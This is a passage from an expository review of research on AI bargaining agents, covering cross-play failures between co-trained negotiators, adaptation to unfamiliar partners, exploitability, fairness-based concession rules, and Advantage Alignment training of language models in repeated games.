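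The comparison with DeepSeek as the partner is more striking. The agent trained with DeepSeek recovered only 75%, compared with 86% and 77% for the co-trained agents, even though it had trained with that partner.

The choice of frozen partner made an even bigger difference. In negotiations with GLM-5.2, replacing the frozen Qwen partner with DeepSeek raised the surplus recovered from 59% to 75%, and co-training added another six points at most. The agent trained with Qwen had learned to exploit a weak partner. It got 76% of the value of all the items in its deals with Qwen, but only 36% with GLM-5.2 and 32% with DeepSeek. The agent trained with DeepSeek did as well with GLM-5.2 as with DeepSeek. A developer who can train with only one frozen partner should therefore choose a strong one.

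Some of the differences in agreement rates may have little to do with bargaining. The models started without any example negotiations, so they had to learn the required message format as well as how to negotiate. The test allowed two retries after an invalid message and then counted the game as a failure, so a model that had learned the format better would record more agreements even if it bargained no better. GLM-5.2 recovered about 90% of the surplus when playing a copy of itself, without any special training, so the co-trained agents still had room to improve.

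The improvements over the frozen-partner agents are statistically significant, but the tests account only for chance differences between scenarios. Wang and colleagues report one co-trained pair at each size, and another training run could have produced a better or worse pair.

The last column shows the main weakness of co-training. The two agents agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but they agreed with copies of themselves only about 71% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that each had adapted to its partner's conventions. The pair's deals were also lopsided, with agent 1 getting 81% of the value of all the items and agent 0 getting 56%.

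Such an uneven split resembles the 6–4 convention of run A in the demand game, where two copies of the policy that demands 6 would never agree but two copies of the policy that demands 4 always would. But both co-trained agents failed with copies of themselves about equally often, so a disagreement over who gets the larger share can't fully explain these failures.

The pair of smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, showed the opposite pattern, agreeing only 51.7% of the time with each other but 64.4% and 62.8% of the time with their own copies. Both still agreed with GLM-5.2 more often than models of the same size trained with frozen partners did. Learning together therefore doesn't always produce a convention that works best within the pair, and it can improve agreement with unfamiliar partners even when the two models often fail to agree with each other.

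General-purpose models such as GLM-5.2 may also be easier to reach a deal with than another specialised negotiator. Wang and colleagues didn't pair agents from separate co-training runs, as would happen if two developers used this method and their agents met. The closest substitute is the games between copies, in which the larger agents left more than a third of the surplus unclaimed.

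## Do trained agents adapt to an unfamiliar partner?

Wang and colleagues' co-trained models reached deals with GLM-5.2, but those deals don't show whether the models adapted to it. Few experiments test whether agents change their play during an encounter with a partner whose convention was missing from training, and the closest ones mostly use games other than bargaining.

### A timetable that looks like adaptation

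In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained agents to negotiate a contract with six optional clauses. Each side has private values for the clauses, with the positive values adding up to 12 and the negative ones to −12. The sides take turns proposing which clauses to include, and they have a deal when one repeats the other's proposal. The negotiation fails if they have no deal after 30 proposals.

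Sunder and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents in three pairs (two selfish, two prosocial, and one of each). Selfish agents received their own score as a reward. Prosocial agents received their own score only if both sides gained and neither could have gained more without the other gaining less. The training produced four kinds of agent, since each type could have a selfish or a prosocial partner.

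Agents that had trained together agreed in 88% to 96% of test negotiations. When two selfish agents from different pairs met, they agreed in only 59%. Their combined score was 0.90, where 1 stands for 12 points and the best possible deals average 1.40. Two selfish agents that had trained together scored 1.23. In surplus recovered, this is a drop from 88% to 64%. (The scores appear to count failed negotiations as zero.)

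The researchers then trained a "meta agent", which chooses at each turn which of the four agents' proposals to send. Its reward was the combined score of both sides, and its training partners were the same four agents, now frozen. It did well with all of them:

| Partner | Agreement rate | Combined score | Surplus recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, trained with prosocial | 94.4% | 1.25 | 89% |
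| Prosocial, trained with selfish | 92.3% | 1.24 | 89% |
| Selfish, trained with prosocial | 90.2% | 1.26 | 90% |
| Selfish, trained with selfish | 86.3% | 1.20 | 86% |

Sunder and colleagues found that the meta agent went through the same sequence of behaviours with every partner. It began with a selfish agent's proposals, moved on to a prosocial agent's, and ended with those of the most generous agent, unless a deal cut the sequence short. The agent had learned a fixed schedule of concessions, much like the hand-written partners that lower their demands as a deadline approaches, although an agent that recognised its partners might produce the same table.

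The timetable works because the game doesn't penalize delay. An agent that opens selfishly loses little with a generous partner, and by becoming more generous later, it reaches deals with stubborn partners that would otherwise fall through.

The meta agent was less impressive with people, the only partners it hadn't trained with. In games with 38 colleagues of the researchers, the meta agent and its human partners scored a combined 1.13. The agent from the all-prosocial pair reached 1.20 with the same people, so steady generosity led to a higher combined score than the meta agent's timetable. The meta agent and the people each won nearly half of their games. This shows only that the two sides were about equally tough, though Sunder and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent imitates human behaviour reasonably well.

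### What a mixed population teaches

The clearest evidence that varied partners can teach an agent to adapt comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Weis and colleagues used, each player earns 1 in a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each encounter lasts 100 rounds.

During training, a learning agent spent half of its encounters with another learner and half with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent remembered the whole encounter but was not told which kind of partner it had.

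Averaging would work quite well with these fixed strategies, because an agent that always defects earns an average of 1 per round from them, the same as cooperators earn with each other. But it would earn almost nothing from a partner that plays tit-for-tat. Weis and colleagues found that agents trained on the fixed strategies learned to identify the one they faced and shifted to the best response within the encounter. Since training had ended by then, the shift must have come from the agents' memory of earlier rounds.

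In the full mix, the learners also came to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training prevented this, and both led to mutual defection:

- In one, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so that learners met only learners.
- In the other, they kept the mix but told each agent its partner's exact strategy, or that the partner was another learner.

The second result probably occurs because an agent that already knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to learn from the partner's moves. The partner therefore can't win the agent's cooperation by rewarding it during the encounter.

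Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation worthwhile for it but keeping the larger share. They then trained two extorting agents against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. In some runs with one of the two learning algorithms, the agents later went back to defecting.

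The lesson about memory and unlabelled partners should carry over to repeated bargaining, because it concerns how an agent learns to use evidence, but the route to cooperation may not. Mutual cooperation in this game gives the largest joint payoff and treats the players equally, so two agents that push each other to cooperate are pushing towards the same outcome. In the demand game, an agent pushes its partner to accept less. Two agents that have learned to do this could end up with either of the incompatible splits from runs A and B, or with no deal.

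The partners in these tests were also only partly new. The fixed test strategies belong to the five-number family used in training, although some members of that family are rare. A random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming within 0.1 of tit-for-tat on all five numbers, so an agent that handles tit-for-tat well has probably learned something more general than a list of replies. A partner that defects in every third round would be outside the family. The learners that cooperated with each other had trained together, so their results don't show how well learners from separate runs would cooperate.

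Ni and colleagues found that a single agent can stop adapting as its partner population grows. They used a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores -1, and either player can opt out of the round for a score of 0. Bob learns the true number at the end of each round. Each training run produces its own code, such as signal A for 1 and signal B for 2, so a Bob from another run has to learn the code during the game.

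With few training partners, a single Bob trained on all of them did about as well as a Bob that identified its partner's type and picked a matching policy. As the number of partners grew, the single Bob settled into a fixed policy and fell behind. It is easy to get stuck this way because a Bob that doesn't know the code guesses correctly a quarter of the time and loses 0.5 per guess on average, so opting out looks better until Bob has learned to use what earlier rounds revealed. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiment may have avoided a similar problem because they had 100 rounds to learn about a partner and use what they learned.

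In the signalling game, a Bob that remembers the revealed numbers can learn a new convention if Alice uses a different signal for each number. It can opt out the first time each of three signals appears, work out the fourth by elimination, and guess correctly in the other rounds. It therefore loses at most three of the 16 rounds with any such code, including one that no training partner used.

Ni and colleagues' method instead chooses from a library of learned responses. They built the full version for the cooking game:

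1. Train a pool of partners and group those that do well in cross-play with one another.
2. Train a specialist for each group, as a best response to its members.
3. For each group, train a network to predict what its members will try to do next, such as picking up an onion. Train one more network on all groups together.
4. During play, find the group whose network makes predictions closest to those of the general network, and let that group's specialist act.

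In tests with ten held-out partners in seven kitchens, the library matched or beat a single agent trained on the whole pool in six kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. In a harder test with up to 75 training partners, both methods improved as the pool grew, but the library improved more.

These results support identifying a partner's type over training one agent for everyone, at least in cooperative games, but they are weaker evidence about new conventions. The researchers made both the training partners and the held-out partners by altering their rewards at random, so the held-out partners were new samples from the same distribution. The signalling game has a similar weakness. Only 24 codes give each number its own signal, and if 50 training partners each used one of these codes, chosen uniformly at random, only about 12% of the codes would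 be missing from the training pool.

A library would also be riskier in bargaining. The method starts each game with a random specialist, which does little harm in a kitchen game. With partners who demand 4, 5 or 6 out of 10, choosing randomly among the three matching demands earns 3.11 on average in the first round, compared with 4 for always opening with the safe demand of 4. As with TALENTS, the library would have no response that works with a partner who demands 7.

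### Inferring values is not inferring a convention

*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, to write down inferences about its bargaining partner before each move. A buyer and a seller haggle over a second-hand item for up to ten turns. Each has a private target price, a private limit, and one of three personas: patient (concedes slowly), balanced, or urgent (concedes quickly).

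One copy of the model plays each side. Training alternates between improving the beliefs and improving the moves. The moves earn the negotiation reward, which for each side is 0 at its limit and 1 at its target, with 0 for no deal. The beliefs earn a separate reward:

belief reward = log P(partner's next message | conversation, agent's move, stated belief)

The program divides this by the length of the message. A belief therefore scores well if it makes the partner's actual reply more predictable, and training doesn't require revealing the partner's true persona or prices.

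The table shows each agent's average reward over the same five partners. The first two agents had no training in negotiation.

| Agent | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before each move | −0.142 | 0.202 |
| Prompted to guess the partner's strategy | −0.202 | 0.235 |
| Trained, without stated beliefs | 0.041 | 0.248 |
| EpiAgent, with only the moves trained | not reported | 0.204 |
| EpiAgent | 0.092 | 0.321 |

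EpiAgent came first in both roles. But the untrained buyers had negative averages without breaking any format rules, so they were agreeing to prices above their own limits. Much of the buyers' improvement therefore came from learning to refuse losing deals, which requires no knowledge of the partner.

In the fourth row, a seller that wrote down beliefs without being trained to do so earned less than a trained seller that wrote none. Stating a belief does not help by itself, and an inaccurate belief may mislead the agent.

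The most direct test replaced only the agent's belief about the partner's persona. The partner was the untrained agent that reasons before each move.

| Belief about the persona | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.009 | 0.406 |
| The agent's own | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| Correct | 0.197 | 0.506 |

The buyer clearly used its beliefs, since replacing them with random ones removed nearly all of its reward. The evidence for the seller is weak, because it earned only 0.023 more with its own beliefs than with random ones, less than the standard deviation of 0.031 reported for its score.

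A random belief is a poor baseline because it can be worse than having none. With the same partner, the trained agent without stated beliefs earned 0.104 as buyer and 0.390 as seller. If this agent represents averaging and the agent with correct beliefs represents an informed agent, EpiAgent closed about 60% of the gap between them as buyer and 34% as seller. The comparison is rough because an agent that doesn't state its beliefs can still react to the conversation.

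The unfamiliar partners used different methods of prompting and training, but all ran on the same base model and had the same three personas as in training. The prompt also described all three personas, so the agent only had to work out which one its partner had. A patient partner played by another company's model might express its patience quite differently.

The larger limitation is that EpiAgent estimates the partner's limit, target price and readiness to concede, but not the principle behind a demand. As with refusals in Deal or No Deal, a seller that turns down an offer of 60 may have a limit of 65, or may have a limit of 40 and be holding out for what it considers its fair share. Even if both sides knew that the seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 80, they would still have to agree on a price in between.

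Li and colleagues' search agent goes further by considering the partner's strategy as well as its private values, but only strategies from the agent's own population.

Rewards on this scale are also a poor measure of surplus. *EpiAgent* reports what each side earned but not how often the pairs reached a deal acceptable to both, so it is unclear from its results whether better beliefs led to more agreements or only to better prices for one side.

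### Learning from earlier negotiations

Repeated negotiations give an agent more evidence about its partner, but language models don't necessarily use it. Liu and colleagues found that two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve over 20 games.

The proof that no policy is best against every partner also shows that, for any policy, there is a partner with which it earns at most 1/M of what the best response would earn, where M is the number of messages the agent could send. That partner accepts a good offer only if it comes with the opening message the policy is least likely to send. It resembles the saboteurs that demand a secret handshake, so the bound is of little use for predicting how a policy will do against ordinary negotiators. More relevant evidence comes from a test of seven prompts, including a cunning, a desperate and a fair-minded one, in which no prompt did best against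 all the others.

Their remedy requires no training. Before each move, the agent does the following:

1. It thinks of five different strategies and writes a possible move for each.
2. A second language model reads the record of earlier games and plays the part of the partner.
3. The agent and this simulated partner play out the rest of the negotiation from each possible move.
4. The agent makes the move that led to the highest reward.

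The table shows how much three models gained from this when they haggled with Gemini over a surplus of 20. The first column of gains is for a simpler method, in which a model compares possible moves and picks one without simulation. The second is for simulation with moves that the agent generated independently, without first thinking of different strategies.

| Agent | Role | Judgement only | Simulation, independent moves | Full method |
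|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | +0.68 | −1.16 | +3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Seller | +2.06 | +2.78 | +2.80 |
| Qwen3 | Buyer | +4.06 | +1.60 | +10.04 |
| Qwen3 | Seller | +18.10 | +11.62 | +18.54 |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | −1.82 | −1.78 | +4.80 |
| Llama 3.3 | Seller | +10.64 | −1.28 | +14.74 |

The full method had the largest gain in every row, with reported margins of about 1.5 to 3, but Liu and colleagues don't state whether the gains are points or percentages of the surplus. The benefit of simulating the partner varied a lot. For two of the three sellers, judgement alone did almost as well, so most of their gain came from considering several moves. For buyers, the full method added between 2.3 and 6.6 to what judgement achieved. Simulation also needs different strategies to compare, since it did little for buyers when the moves were generated independently.

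When Gemini used the method against Claude, Qwen and Llama, it gained 5.4 to 6.9 as buyer and 4.1 to 5.2 as seller. Asking Gemini to think longer changed its result by −2.2 to +1.7.

Two further results suggest that the agent was learning how its partner bargains. As the record of earlier games grew, the simulated partner became better at picking the move that would work best with the real partner. The method also kept its lead when the seller's cost changed in every game, so the agent wasn't just remembering a price the partner had once accepted.

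Since the agent had no training partners, every partner was new to it. But all of them were general-purpose language models, which tend to make fairly similar demands, and none followed a deliberately unfamiliar convention. The prompt also tells the simulated partner, when unsure, to give the reply that is best for the agent. Over 20 games, this encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from refusals, but in a single negotiation with a partner that insists on an unusual share, an ambitious offer could lose the agent the deal.

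Liu and colleagues also show how errors in the simulated partner add up. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the simulation gets each of five replies wrong by at most 0.02 in probability, its estimate of any plan is off by at most 0.10. The agent could overrate the plan it chooses by 0.10 and underrate a better one by the same amount, so it could lose up to 0.20. (The paper gives the maximum loss as 0.10 in such a case, which overlooks the second error.)

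The method uses many more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In a test of different numbers of possible moves, Gemini gained 12.1 with four moves and used about 11 times as many tokens as it did without the method. With ten moves, it gained 12.7 and used about 29 times as many.

These figures measure the agent's own payoff, not recovered surplus. Liu and colleagues also tested a resource-exchange game, where trade can benefit both sides, and found that total value was highest when both agents used the method.

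### Knowing a partner's strategy and acting on it

An agent may identify its partner correctly and still respond badly. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates identifying a partner from responding well, using rock-paper-scissors and a simple form of poker. One language model plays and never changes. After each game, a second model reads the record and writes notes for the player. The researchers trained this second model based on how well the player did in the next game. Neither game has a surplus to divide, so the results concern only adaptation.

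The table shows average scores over five games with the same opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the score is rounds won minus rounds lost, out of six.

| What the player receives | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A plan written by an experienced human player | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained model | 3.28 | 2.03 |

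An accurate description of the opponent helped surprisingly little. The trained notes helped much more, partly because they contained instructions for the player and changed as results came in. A bargaining agent might likewise state correctly that its partner insists on 7 out of 10 and still demand 4.

The held-out opponents were a stricter test than fresh draws from the training population, because they kept the training opponents' general aims but changed what triggered a certain behaviour or when it appeared. A comparable test in bargaining would train an agent with partners that concede near the deadline and test it with partners that concede after two refusals. That test still wouldn't include a partner with a new idea of what share it deserves.

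Cai and colleagues also changed the opponent after five games without clearing the player's notes. In rock-paper-scissors, the player then scored 2.56 over the next five games. It scored 3.28 when it started fresh against the second opponent, and 5.22 when it had already played five games against that opponent. The old notes lowered its score, but it still scored far higher than it did without notes.

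In poker, by contrast, the player scored 3.26 after a change of opponent, compared with 2.03 from a fresh start and 3.58 after five earlier games with the same opponent. Notes about a different opponent helped nearly as much as notes about the current one, which means that much of their value in poker probably came from general advice. If the experiment had only compared players with and without notes, the whole improvement would have looked like the result of knowing the opponent.

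The notes were less effective against opponents that changed often. In poker, the score fell to 1.21 when the opponent changed every two games, and to 1.25 when a single opponent kept notes of its own. Cai and colleagues attribute the main failures to the model's caution. It revises a belief only after seeing enough evidence, so an opponent can let it settle on a counter-strategy and then reverse its own play.

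## When an accommodating agent is exploited

An agent that fits its demands to its partner's is easy to exploit. An agent's exploitability is how much a partner can gain at its expense by tailoring its play to that agent. The agent in the earlier example opens by demanding 4 out of 10, then plays the best response to its partner's last demand. This rule helped it with a held-out partner who demanded 7, but a partner that knows the rule can demand 9 every time. The first round fails and the agent then settles for 1 in each later round, so over ten rounds it averages 0.9 per round and its partner averages 8.1. An averaging agent that always demands 4 is safer, because its partner can't do better than demand 6.

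### Honest disagreement and cheating

Stastny and colleagues studied this trade-off in four repeated games:

- The first is the prisoner's dilemma.
- In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best if each takes only its own.
- The third game repeats the small game from the first section, where a matching choice pays either 4 and 1 or 2 each.
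- In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, two coins appear at once. Both players have to step on the cooperation coin together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can take the other coin, called the disagreement coin.

The prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate, while the other two games have several. In the bargaining Coin Game, the players get the largest total payoff by always taking the cooperation coin. A more equal outcome requires occasionally letting the player who gains less from that coin take a disagreement coin.

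The experiments used two learning methods. With LOLA, each agent considers how its play will change what its partner learns next. The other method, amTFT, adapts tit-for-tat to complex games. It trains a pair of policies to maximise a welfare function, along with a punishing policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares what its partner earned with what the partner would have earned by cooperating. If the partner seems to be cheating, the agent punishes it for a while and then cooperates again. The welfare function was either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

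In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play even when they shared a welfare function, and usually much worse when they didn't. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but its runs in the third game still settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed when paired.

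Agents trained with amTFT failed for a different reason in each bargaining game. Nobody gains from a mismatch in the third game, so the agents didn't treat it as cheating, and they had no other way to respond to it. In the bargaining Coin Game, they sometimes mistook a partner with a different idea of fairness for a cheater and punished it.

### Agents that can switch

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one:

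1. The agent starts with one function from the set, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set.
3. If the partner's behaviour looks like cheating, the agent punishes it as before.

The table shows normalised scores in the bargaining Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible outcome under at least one of the two welfare functions. The paper doesn't label which player the rows represent, but it lists player 1's set first elsewhere, so they are probably player 1's.

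| | Total payoff | Inequality-averse | Can use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Can use either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairings score 0.12 and 0.92, so testing only one seating would have been misleading. This resembles the crossed runs A and B in the demand game, where one pairing demanded too much and the other too little. The low score probably comes from the pairing in which each player's welfare function favours its own seat. One player expects the cooperation coin every time, while the other takes disagreement coins and is punished for it. With the seats reversed, each player accepts the outcome that favours the other.

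The players recover most of the lost score if one of them is flexible and adopts its rigid partner's idea of fairness. If the second player can also maximise the total payoff, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69. If the first player can also follow the inequality-averse function, the score rises to 0.91.

Stastny and colleagues argue that adding a welfare function to an agent's set should leave neither player worse off, but the table suggests that this isn't always true in practice. The players score 0.82 when both maximise the total payoff, but only 0.69 when the second player can use either welfare function. The flexible agent may start with the wrong function or misread its partner. It also has to know its partner's rewards, and it could still mistake a partner for a cheat if that partner's welfare function is missing from its set.

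### How well can two stubborn agents do?

Some of the surplus lost in cross-play is the price of being hard to exploit. Let A and B be two conventions, each of them a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 brings its policy from A and player 2 brings its policy from B. Write V1(A) for what player 1 earns when both players follow A, and V1(cross) for what it earns in the mixed pair. Then

V1(cross) ≤ V1(B)

V2(cross) ≤ V2(A)

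The first line holds because player 1's policy from B is a best response to player 2's policy from B, so player 1 can't earn more against that partner by using its policy from A. The second line follows the same way.

Stastny and colleagues state a stronger limit, that each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under A and B. This follows if each player uses the convention it prefers, since its payoff under the other convention is then the smaller one. It doesn't follow just from A and B being equilibria. Suppose both players in a game of chicken get 0.5 if they both give way, and if only one is aggressive, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. Let A and B be the two equilibria in which one player is aggressive and the other gives way. If each player uses its policy from the equilibrium in which it gives way, both get 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 the stronger limit allows.

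Stubborn bargainers bring the conventions they prefer, so the stronger limit applies to them. If player 1 insists on a 6–4 split and player 2 insists on 4–6, neither can earn more than 4, so together they recover at most 80% of the surplus. In the third game, one player favours getting 4 and leaving 1 for the other, who favours 2 each. They can earn at most 2 and 1 respectively, which is 60% of the largest joint payoff.

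These are upper limits, and actual results can be far worse. If the conventions are 5.1–4.9 and 4.9–5.1, the limit is 98% of the surplus, but two agents that each insist on 5.1 get nothing unless they have some way to fall back after a disagreement.

A bad fallback can make the failure permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove that agents with different conventions can each follow their own perfectly and still punish each other forever. Each agent follows its convention until its partner departs from it once, and from then on minimizes the partner's reward. Two agents with the same convention never trigger the punishment, so a self-play test wouldn't reveal the problem.

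To recover the whole surplus, one side has to give way. But if player 1 drops to 4 whenever its partner insists on 6, a partner that would have accepted 4 can gain by insisting on 6. Player 1's 6–4 convention is then no longer an equilibrium. This problem comes from each player's incentives, so better communication doesn't remove it.

### What stubborn training partners teach

Training against frozen partners makes an agent more likely to concede. A frozen partner that demands 6 will keep demanding 6 however often the agent refuses, so each refusal loses the agent 4 without changing the partner's demand. The more such partners the population contains, the more the agent practises conceding. Adding partners who demand 7, 8 and 9 widens the range of conventions the agent can handle, but also teaches it to accept 3, 2 and 1.

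The harm may appear only after deployment, when other developers can choose their agents in response to the accommodating one. If they know it gives in, their best choice is to deploy agents that demand 9. Those agents earn nothing when they meet one another. Testing with ordinary held-out partners won't reveal the problem, because the researchers chose those partners without regard to the agent's weaknesses.

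DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, measured how much a hard bargainer can gain from a learner. They ran eight algorithms in 11 small games, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and 200,000 rounds per match. One algorithm, Bully, commits to the deal that is best for itself and punishes its partner for refusing. Against Q-learning, a standard method that learns a best response by trial and error, Bully earned 0.88 and the learner about 0.66, averaged over both player positions. When two Bullies played each other, they earned only 0.46 each.

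A direct test of exploitability is to freeze the trained agent, train a new partner to earn as much as possible against it, and record both payoffs. Weis and colleagues used this method to produce the extorting agents described earlier.

### Learning partners and exploiters

The most direct safeguard is to include partners that learn during training. If a partner lowers its demands after several refusals, the agent can learn that refusing leads to better offers. The partner must keep learning long enough to respond, either within an encounter or over several updates. A league can also include self-interested exploiters, as described earlier.

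*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests how exploitable agents are in a game where they share a resource and can contest a free rider's claim. A contest wastes some of the resource but limits what the free rider can take. The agents' measured exploitability would be 6 without protection. It was between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on how wasteful contests were, after training against one fixed adversary that always claimed the resource. Training against a growing pool of learned exploiters reduced it to between 1.20 and 1.51.

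However, these figures come from tests with an exploiter that was itself learning and could be deterred. When contests were very wasteful, an adversary committed to claiming every time took more than the trained exploiter. A developer should test with both kinds of adversary, since failing to train a successful exploiter doesn't prove that none exists.

### Limits on concession

A developer can also set a minimum share. Suppose an agent in a long repeated demand game refuses to accept less than 4. A partner that adapts its demand to the agent will ask for 6, so the agent gets 4 instead of the 1 it would get without a minimum. But the agent earns nothing from a frozen partner that insists on 7, when it could have earned 3.

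The minimum helps the agent only if enough partners respond to it. Suppose a fraction s of them choose their demands to suit the agent and the rest always demand 7. The agent then earns 4s with the minimum and s + 3(1 − s) without it, so the minimum is better only if s is above one half. In a frozen population s is zero, so training against one would remove the minimum even if the agent later needed it.

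DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF, begins by learning a best response to its partner. If its earnings stay clearly below a fairness threshold, it switches to an egalitarian deal, which makes the smaller of the two players' gains as large as possible, and enforces it by punishing the partner for departing from it. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, when such a deal is enforceable, an exploitative partner can't earn more than its fair share in the long run.

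Bully earned 0.61 against LAFF, well below the 0.88 it earned against Q-learning. LAFF itself earned 0.52, less than the 0.66 that Q-learning got by giving in. LAFF's resistance therefore lowered the combined payoff by about a quarter. The benefit of resisting is that it deters developers from choosing Bully. A developer whose agent will face LAFF does best to choose LAFF too, since two copies earned about 0.76 each.

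This deterrence is incomplete because pairing Bully with Q-learning is also stable. Two developers could each choose Bully in the hope that the other will choose a learner. LAFF itself tries bullying its partner and continues if that works. In three of the 11 games, it persistently fell short of its target with partners it should have handled. DiGiovanni and Tewari also acknowledge that a fixed fairness threshold may prevent deals with agents that follow another reasonable standard. Stastny and colleagues wanted flexible agents to resolve that disagreement.

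### Giving way without rewarding the demand

An agent can accept a deal it considers unfair without encouraging unfair demands if its partner also gets less than the fair deal would have given it. The forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes this rule. In its example, two agents get 8 each without cooperation and could get 12 each with it. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and its partner 13, because the partner would profit from claiming a different idea of fairness. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner, because the partner would have done better with the fair deal. This second deal recovers 5 of the 8 units of surplus available from cooperation.

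A commenter suggests a more generous version, in which each side gets what the *other* considers its fair share. If both bargainers think they deserve 6 and their partner deserves 4, each gets 4. This recovers 80% of the surplus, exactly the limit derived above. But a partner loses nothing by exaggerating. If it claims to deserve 9, it still gets 4, while the agent gets only 1. Under the original rule, each further concession by the agent must also reduce the partner's payoff, so the partner has a reason to be moderate.

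In the demand game, an agent that sees its partner's demand before responding can protect itself from exploitation by refusing unfair demands at random. Suppose the agent considers 5 fair and its partner demands x, where x is more than 5. If the agent gives way with a probability just below 5/x and otherwise refuses, the partner averages slightly less than 5 whatever the value of x, so it can't gain by asking for more than half.

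| Partner's demand | Chance the agent gives way | Agent's average | Partner's average | Surplus recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 5.00 | 83% |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 5.00 | 71% |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 5.00 | 56% |

Always refusing would also deter a partner from demanding 6, but it would recover nothing if the partner sincerely considered 6 fair, whereas random refusals recover 83%. They deter a partner only if it knows the rule or plays long enough to learn it. Against a frozen partner that demands 6, the agent earns 3.33 instead of the 4 it could get by always conceding, so ordinary training would teach it to stop refusing.

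If agents can read each other's code, they can agree in advance on what to do when their demands conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate. Each program first computes what would happen if both followed their usual strategies. If the result would be wasteful, each specifies a set of better outcomes it would accept, and if the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap.

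They prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player does at least as well in expectation if it is willing to renegotiate this way. When both are willing, each gets at least the worst payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting for their users. One slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its user's favourite slot, there is no meeting, but renegotiation guarantees each user at least 1.

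The guarantee is safe because adding these fallback outcomes doesn't reward a partner for making harder demands. But it is very weak in the demand game. With whole-number demands from 1 to 9, each player's worst efficient payoff is 1, so the guarantee covers only 20% of the surplus between them. If 6–4 and 4–6 were the only efficient outcomes, each player's worst payoff would be 4, and the guarantee would cover 80%. The proof also assumes that each program can read the other's code exactly, which rival developers may not allow.

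### Language models that resist exploitation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games in which players divide items. In one, Trust-and-Split, each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then says how many of the ten coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see the hands and requests before the next round, and the game lasts ten rounds.

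Ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model maximising its own reward, led to greedy play in all three games. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, which changes the credit an agent receives for its actions in round t to

A(t) + β × γ × B(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t − k) × A(k)]

A(t) is how much better the agent did from round t onwards than in comparable games, and B(t) is the same for its partner. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. Training rewards actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has been doing badly. The agent needs its partner's results only during training.

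Eight training runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model gave these average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents had trained to maximise the pair's total reward, and the greedy agents to maximise their own. The last column is the combined payoff as a share of the highest possible total, 100.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Share of highest total |
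|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Its copy | 49.9 | 49.9 | 100% |
| Greedy | Its copy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55% |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68% |
| Advantage Alignment | Its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83% |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56% |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82% |

With a greedy partner, the agent trained with Advantage Alignment earned 8.7 more than the cooperative agent did, although the pair's total was lower. The partner also no longer benefited from being greedy, since it earned only 30.0, compared with 41.6 for a copy that cooperated. However, the agent took advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally.

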